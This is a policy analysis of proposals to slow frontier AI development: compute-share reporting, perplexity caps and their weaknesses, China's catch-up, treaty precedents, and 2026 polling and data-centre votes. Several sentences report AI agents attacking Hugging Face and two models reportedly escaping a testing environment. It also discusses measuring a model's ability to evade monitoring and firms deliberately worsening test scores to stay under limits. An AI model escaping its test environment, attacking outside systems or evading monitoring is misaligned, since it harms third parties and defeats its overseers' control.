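In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen, who helped develop the AI Futures Project's proposals for slowing American companies, describe how those records might be used. A company would log every job its chips run, with details such as who started it, how long it took and what code or data it used. The company would convert hours on different kinds of chip into a common unit. AI and human reviewers would then separate the jobs that help make models more capable from those that don't.

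About every two weeks, the company would publish the share of its computing power that went to each purpose. It would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as not improving capabilities, so that outsiders could judge whether the label was fair. A third-party auditor would verify the disclosure.

In one example of a company that isn't slowing down, capabilities research takes 66% of computing power, which seems to include 2% spent on serving customers in ways that feed back into training. Another 19% only serves customers, 7% is idle, and the rest goes to misuse filters and other research. In the example where the company slows down, capabilities research falls to 20% and serving customers rises to 51%.

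These are illustrations, and 66% may be high for some companies. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and customers in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024.

Cutting research's share of computing power from 66% to 20% would leave researchers with 30% of what they had before. But OpenAI's total computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, the total would grow 3.3-fold in about ten months, which would return researchers to their original amount. Progress would still be slower than without the rule, but a government that wanted to hold research computing down would have to keep lowering the permitted share or limit the total as well.

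Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities research if it helps capabilities at all, even if it also helps safety, so the auditor doesn't have to judge anyone's motives. The rule has a serious downside: a lot of alignment research makes models more useful, and a company near its limit would have a reason to cut that research first. The August proposal by Lifland and colleagues avoids this problem by letting companies do whatever they call safety research as long as they publish it.

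Dean and Larsen don't think their basic system is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a real limit would pressure companies to evade it. With additional measures, they think the error could be kept to about 6% despite that pressure. If that means six percentage points of all computing power, a company that reported 20% might be using 26%, which is still far below 66%. The 6% is a forecast of how the audit would perform, so it needs testing before anyone relies on it.

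They also want the figures reported in a document that carries legal liability, such as a company's financial disclosures. Executives might still lie, but directors who could be punished for a false figure would have their own reason to check it, and they can see far more of the company than an auditor can.

### OpenAI's yardstick

Limits on computing power restrict what goes into a model, but OpenAI would prefer to limit how capable the model is. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

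A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came at position i, then over N tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

Pachocki wants developers to commit to limits based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and on other measurements. They would not cross those limits until people had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone for that progress is a successor to the present method of checking a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at prediction scores of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Lower scores are better, and a model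 that gave the right token a 50% chance every time would score 0.69.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's published figures for log-perplexity, a score that falls as models improve. They found that it fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A drop from 0.70 to 0.68 would take about eleven months at the old rate but less than seven weeks at the new one, which would leave very little time to agree on a limit and find out whether a model has reached it.

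Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and these would loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Constantin points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Those omissions matter more than the choice of measure, since a company could endorse the principle without any limit ever stopping it.

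### Kaplan's objections

Four days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with the company's own figures. He considers perplexity an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit.

The first is that it measures only pretraining. Reinforcement learning, the next stage, teaches a model to solve problems by rewarding good answers, and can make it much more capable without changing its log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3. These comparisons come from 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's essay.

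Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores, although they came out almost three years apart. So a limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 might have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released until the end of 2025.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss by studying 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose by 6.9 points a year on a standard index, which is 52% of the 13.3 points for the best open models overall (margin of error 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would transfer exactly, particularly once a cap had pushed companies to look for improvement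 elsewhere. Still, halving the speed would be a large slowdown, and supporters of pacing might be happy with it.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could, with almost no effort, make its score worse without making its model weaker. Ivanov gives the absurd example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, yet it could be as capable as any other model. The same problem applies to any capability test used as a limit. Companies normally want high scores, so their published results are more likely to overstate their models' capabilities than understate them, but a limit would give them a reason to seek low scores.

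The third objection is that if governments or companies restrict only pretraining, developers will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning environments (the tasks on which a model practises) contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also cites Anthropic's reply that laboratories could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

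Davidmanheim raises a technical problem that is easier to solve, which is that scores per token aren't comparable between models that split text differently. Anthropic's models, for example, use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total score of 700 (lower is better), the one that splits it into 1,000 tokens scores 0.70 per token and the one that splits it into 1,250 scores 0.56, so the second would look far more advanced. Dividing by the number of letters instead would remove the difference, and an outside body could test every model on the same secret text.

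Kaplan would keep pretraining loss but also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. That seems better than any single number, and it covers the dangers people worry about. It would also give companies more to argue over, because a model could pass one test and fail another. Anthropic has an interest in which measures are used, since a limit on pretraining alone would restrict some companies more than others, and OpenAI has the same kind of interest in a measure it chose.

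A government could combine these methods for American companies and use embedded evaluators to check the results. Asking for the same access in China would be much harder, because foreign inspectors would learn right away how good Chinese models are.

### Would China take the lead?

Opponents of a pause argue that it would give China the lead. If American companies are nine months ahead and stop completely while Chinese ones continue at their normal speed, the lead disappears in nine months.

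Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. According to Epoch AI, a company with less computing power can catch up in three main ways: finding better methods faster than the leaders, copying the leaders' innovations, or using the leaders' models, for example by training on their outputs. Only the first works without a leader to follow. OpenAI also spends about ten times as much on computing as Z.ai or MiniMax. Some of that spending goes toward finding out which ideas fail, and a follower that took the lead would have to do more of that work itself.

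The table shows how long a nine-month lead would last at different speeds.

| American progress | China at normal speed | China at three quarters | China at half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halted | 9 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| Half speed | 18 months | 36 months | The lead never closes |

How fast China would advance without American help is uncertain. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quotes an unnamed American official who sees distillation as the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) also reports that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to double if it can no longer use Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. That slowdown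 would roughly match the half-speed column, though export controls would be the cause, not an American pause.

The argument of Lifland and colleagues has a gap, because a pause on new models would leave existing American models on sale, and Chinese companies could keep learning from them until they had nearly caught up. The argument therefore gives more reason to think that China would struggle to pull far ahead than that it would fail to catch up. It also favours a slowdown over a halt, since American companies would be much harder to catch if they kept developing models at half speed.

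China might also agree to slow down, though its officials have mostly spoken about safety and international rules. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that a driver can't press the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work, which supports developing safety measures but doesn't commit China to slowing down. Several Chinese scientists have gone further. In Beijing in March 2024, they joined Bengio and other Western researchers in declaring that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Amodei's proposed limits on recursive self-improvement have much the same purpose, so an agreement on that point may be easier to reach than a general pause.

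The United States and China have begun with a smaller measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The White House announced steps towards it in September 2026, during a Chinese state visit. A hotline could stop one side from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, and it would give officials some practice in sharing bad news. It wouldn't limit AI development, and neither side could use it to check what the other was training.

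### What earlier agreements suggest

Nuclear arms control shows that rivals who distrust each other can accept limits. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict their long-range missiles, and each used satellites to check on the other. Later treaties added on-site inspections. New START, in force from 2011 to 2026, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year.

Missiles are much easier to limit than AI. Inspectors can count launchers, which have no civilian use, whereas the same data centre can run a chatbot or train the next model. Better methods can also make AI hardware effectively six times as powerful in a year, which doesn't happen with launchers. Most importantly, a country that hid a few extra missiles from a rival with thousands would gain almost nothing, but a hidden training run might give it a decisive lead, so inspectors would have to catch nearly every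 violator. The Biological Weapons Convention is a more worrying comparison, because it covers laboratories that also have peaceful uses. It had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly built an enormous weapons programme after signing it in 1972.

For companies, the usual precedent is the moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments, which join genes from different organisms. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments until they understood the dangers, and researchers seem to have complied. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced most of the moratorium with rules that required more secure laboratories for riskier experiments. Amodei's idea that capabilities should advance only as fast as safeguards is similar.

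The biologists had several advantages that AI developers lack. They had little money at stake, since the first big biotechnology companies did not yet exist. They could reduce the danger with measures they already understood, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The US government also paid for much of the research, so when it turned the Asilomar recommendations into formal guidelines in 1976, it could cut off funding to anyone who ignored them. AI companies raise their money from private investors, so a government would need legislation or control of the chips to have similar power over them.

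## What the public thinks, and why the 2026 warnings spread

A law to slow AI would need public support. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, but fewer than a third want companies to stop developing powerful systems when the poll also offers slowing down as an option. Few count AI among their most important issues.

### How many people fear extinction

In 2026, between 27% and 73% of Americans seemed to fear that AI would end humanity, depending largely on how the pollster asked. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of registered voters thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. When YouGov (2026) asked people how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", 45% were very or somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)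 found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

Quinnipiac's poll, published on 30 September after the warnings from Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei, put fear of AI 28 percentage points higher than YouGov's poll had in the spring. That gap doesn't measure how much fear grew over the summer, because the polls asked different questions. Quinnipiac's "could potentially threaten" is a much weaker claim than YouGov's "will cause the end". YouGov also let people answer "not sure", and its figure rises to 54% if the 18% who did are excluded.

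Neither question measures p(doom). Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand may be very concerned because the outcome would be so terrible, while someone else with the same estimate may be unconcerned because it probably won't happen.

YouGov has repeated its question, so its polls are a better guide to change. In 2023, it found 46% of Americans concerned about AI causing human extinction, though at least four other possible causes worried more people. MarketingProfs reports that the figure was 36% at the end of 2024. By spring 2026, before most of that year's warnings, it had returned almost to its 2023 level, at 45%. By September, 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives had barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Some of the rise among liberals may also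 have come before September.

Many people probably answer such questions without much thought. When YouGov asked in March 2026 about the danger that "a technology" would end the human race, 41% were concerned. AI is a technology, so this figure should be at least as high as the 45% who were concerned about AI. The four-point gap could be chance, but AI researchers made the same kind of mistake when AI Impacts asked them about extinction through loss of control.

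### Slow down, pause or stop

Quinnipiac gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. About 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

Campaigners report much more support for a halt. The Future of Life Institute found that 64% of adults wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers had proved it safe. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported similar support for a specific bill. The article appeared 13 days before Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill, so respondents could only have judged a description of it.

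These results are compatible with Quinnipiac's. If a pollster asks only whether people support a pause, many people who prefer slower development will say yes, because they would rather pause than continue at the current pace. In Quinnipiac's poll, 77% wanted companies to stop or slow down, and about six in ten of those chose slowing down. A sponsor can get a majority for a pause without loaded wording by leaving out the option to slow down.

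Poll results on safety standards depend less on who sponsors the poll. In June, the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stricter rules, gave likely voters a series of choices, and they chose mandatory safety and security standards over every alternative (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). Quinnipiac University, which has no obvious stake in the answer, found that 86% favoured independent standards even if they slowed AI development. In a survey that ended in March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

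Mentioning China seems to make only a small difference to support for caution. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which 80% of voters preferred a careful approach and 20% preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll whose one-page results name no sponsor, 76% of likely voters prioritised safety and 12% innovation, or 86% to 14% without the undecided. The samples, dates and wording differ, so China's effect could be larger or smaller than this six-point gap.

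Neither poll asked whether the United States should slow down if China does not. People who oppose reckless AI development might still not want the country to fall behind. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it important for the United States to be the leader in AI.

The September warnings do not seem to have changed many people's minds about the pace of AI. In March, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 57% said AI was developing too fast, or 67% excluding those who were not sure. YouGov (2026) found 71% in May, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports 64% in late September. Different pollsters produced these figures, so the apparent fall since May may not be real, but there is no sign of a jump after the warnings.

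| Poll | When | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | Concern that AI will end the human race | 45% concerned, 18% not sure |
| Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Is extinction because of AI likely? | 27% likely |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | Adults | Concern that AI could threaten human survival | 73% concerned |
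| Quinnipiac University Poll | Same | Same | Four options for the pace of development | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| Future of Life Institute | 2025 | Adults | "Immediate pause" until proved safe | 64% in favour |
| Balara | December 2025 | Registered voters | Careful, or rapid to stay ahead of China | 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| *Trump and AI* | 15–16 September 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Safety or innovation | 76% safety, 12% innovation |
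| Blue Rose Research | 11 March 2026 | 6,594 people online | Pace of AI | 57% too fast, 15% not sure |
| YouGov | 9–11 May 2026 | Adults | Pace of AI | 71% too fast |
| Labow | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Pace of AI | 64% too fast |

Democrats and Republicans may be moving apart on whether AI is developing too fast. In May, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought it was, compared with 76% and 54% in late September. Trump had come out against slowing down by then, which may have influenced some Republicans. But *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half of adults said the same about competing with China.

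### Britain and other countries

Worry was growing in Britain too, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published after the September warnings. It is hard to say whether Britons fear extinction more than Americans do, because YouGov asked them different questions. On 10 September 2026 it asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect", while it asked Americans about their concern. A person could consider extinction realistic but very unlikely, and not worry about it.

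Countries differ widely in milder attitudes, such as general concern about AI. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, August 2026) reported that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. When the Pew Research Center asked that question in 25 countries in 2025, about half of people in the United States and Italy were mainly concerned, but only 16% in South Korea were. An international pause would need the support of governments whose voters are much less worried than Americans.

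### Few people rank AI first

Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of the voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely.

Jain's headline that these voters "don't care" goes too far. Someone can care about extinction and still put the cost of living first, particularly if they doubt that politicians could prevent extinction. The voters may also have called extinction "likely" without really believing it, since people who expected AI to kill them would presumably want to talk about little else.

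People worry more about other dangers from AI than about extinction. In YouGov's spring survey, 63% were very concerned about deepfakes (fake video and audio) and 45% about AI replacing jobs, compared with 18% for extinction. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29% named electricity prices as their biggest concern, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so.

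A politician who reads that 73% of voters are concerned about human survival should therefore not expect that concern to decide their votes. The polls are better evidence that the public would put up little resistance to a slowdown at first. Support might fall once a slowdown had visible downsides, such as a delayed medicine or a Chinese lead in AI, and few pollsters have asked about those.

### Why Coxon's thread reached so many people

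Jacob Coxon's resignation thread drew more than 100 million views in about two days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with 6.1 million for Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, and about 1 million in 48 hours for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026.

Lichtenberg's article appeared in Fortune, which says its journalists used generative AI as a research tool and that an editor verified the information. Some of it is still wrong or misleading. Lichtenberg at one point describes the 100 million views as 100 million accounts, and Huamani wrote of 100 million people. One person can view a post several times, so the real audience was smaller. Lichtenberg also counts Sanders's bill as part of the political response, although Sanders announced it before Coxon resigned.

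Leike's and Coxon's posts made different claims, although Lichtenberg calls them "nearly identical". Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", whereas Coxon wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A warning that readers could die by a given date would probably spread further than a complaint about a company's priorities.

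Coxon also had support from people still working at Anthropic, including Hubinger, Marks and the safety researcher Joe Benton, who called the account "broadly accurate". *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, 1966) suggests why this support would be persuasive. A convicted criminal persuaded few of the students who read his views when he argued for weaker courts, but was very persuasive when he argued for stronger ones. Anthropic's employees were also arguing against their apparent interests, and Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The employees' support probably explains the press coverage and the reaction in Congress, where Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", better than it explains the first few million views, because people had to see the post before its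 supporters could persuade them.

Recent events made the warning easier to believe, but they can't be the whole explanation for why it spread. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer, and OpenAI announced its proof of a Millennium Prize problem on the day Coxon resigned. Leike and Sharma had posted before these events. However, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a testing environment. That statement had far more senior supporters than Coxon did but, in Lichtenberg's account, much less effect.

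The same objection applies to anger about data centres. Lichtenberg reports that a majority of Americans first opposed them in February or March 2026, and that by September at least 71% opposed having one nearby. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that the share angry about AI in general rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Gallup (2026) also found that attitudes to AI had worsened after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. So Coxon had a more receptive audience than Leike did. But the July statement had almost the same audience as Coxon, and people who are angry about their electricity bills do not necessarily believe that AI will kill everyone.

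Luck may have mattered more than any of these. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein describe how repetition makes a claim seem more plausible, so more people repeat it. Some take its popularity as evidence, while others go along to avoid disapproval. This can happen to true claims as well as false ones, so we can't infer from 100 million views whether Coxon was right.

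In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested how luck affects which songs become popular. They offered more than 14,000 people a choice of 48 unknown songs and divided most of them into eight groups, where people could see how often others in their group had downloaded each song. Different songs became hits in different groups, although the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. Coxon's thread may similarly have needed both a strong message and early luck, such as a repost by someone with a large following.

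A cascade is a convenient explanation because it fits any post that spreads. It would be more convincing if belief had risen along with attention, but the evidence for that is mixed. Concern about extinction rose among liberals but not among conservatives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. Three resignation posts and one joint statement are too few to distinguish between the explanations, but the explanations account for why people noticed Coxon better than they show that Coxon changed what people thought.

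### How the press covers warnings and disagreement

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) found that nearly 60% of British news articles about AI concerned industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. If reporting still works this way, that would help explain why a junior researcher leaving Anthropic got more attention than professors who had given similar warnings for years.

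Reporters can also mislead people about how far experts agree. In experiments described in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016), participants saw how many experts took each side of an issue. Those who also read one comment from each side were worse at distinguishing issues on which nearly all the experts agreed from issues on which they were divided, even though they had the exact numbers.

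With AI extinction, people are at least as likely to make the opposite mistake and overestimate how much experts agree. Axios' first report on the resignation quoted three worried Anthropic researchers. A reader could have taken their view as typical of the field, although the median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%.

Headlines about polls exaggerated too. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported a Politico poll in which most people thought AI could destroy humanity, but people can believe that without being terrified. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) used the word "fear", while The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk.

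### What the data-centre votes measured

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against the data centres in nearly every case, Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

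These votes are stronger evidence of opposition than any poll, because the voters were giving up benefits such as construction jobs and tax revenue. But such measures tend to reach the ballot in places where opponents are already organised, so the voters were not a representative sample of the country, and a national vote might have been much closer.

Local votes on data centres are poor evidence of what the public thinks about extinction risk or a pause. Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution. A voter could want AI to advance as fast as possible but oppose a noisy building next door, or fear extinction but support the building because the town needs the money. Some voters may have considered both local effects and AI risk, but the results do not show how many.

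Local bans could slow AI a little, whatever the voters' reasons. Lichtenberg cites an estimate that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. That is a fifth of the $650 billion that four of the largest technology companies planned to spend, according to Bloomberg. The comparison exaggerates the effect, since many delayed projects will go ahead and companies can build elsewhere.

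Campaigners for a pause might still hope to recruit these voters, perhaps by backing Sanders's bill to halt data-centre construction. That alliance would be fragile, because companies could win over many of the voters by paying for their own power stations and using less water, without making AI any safer.
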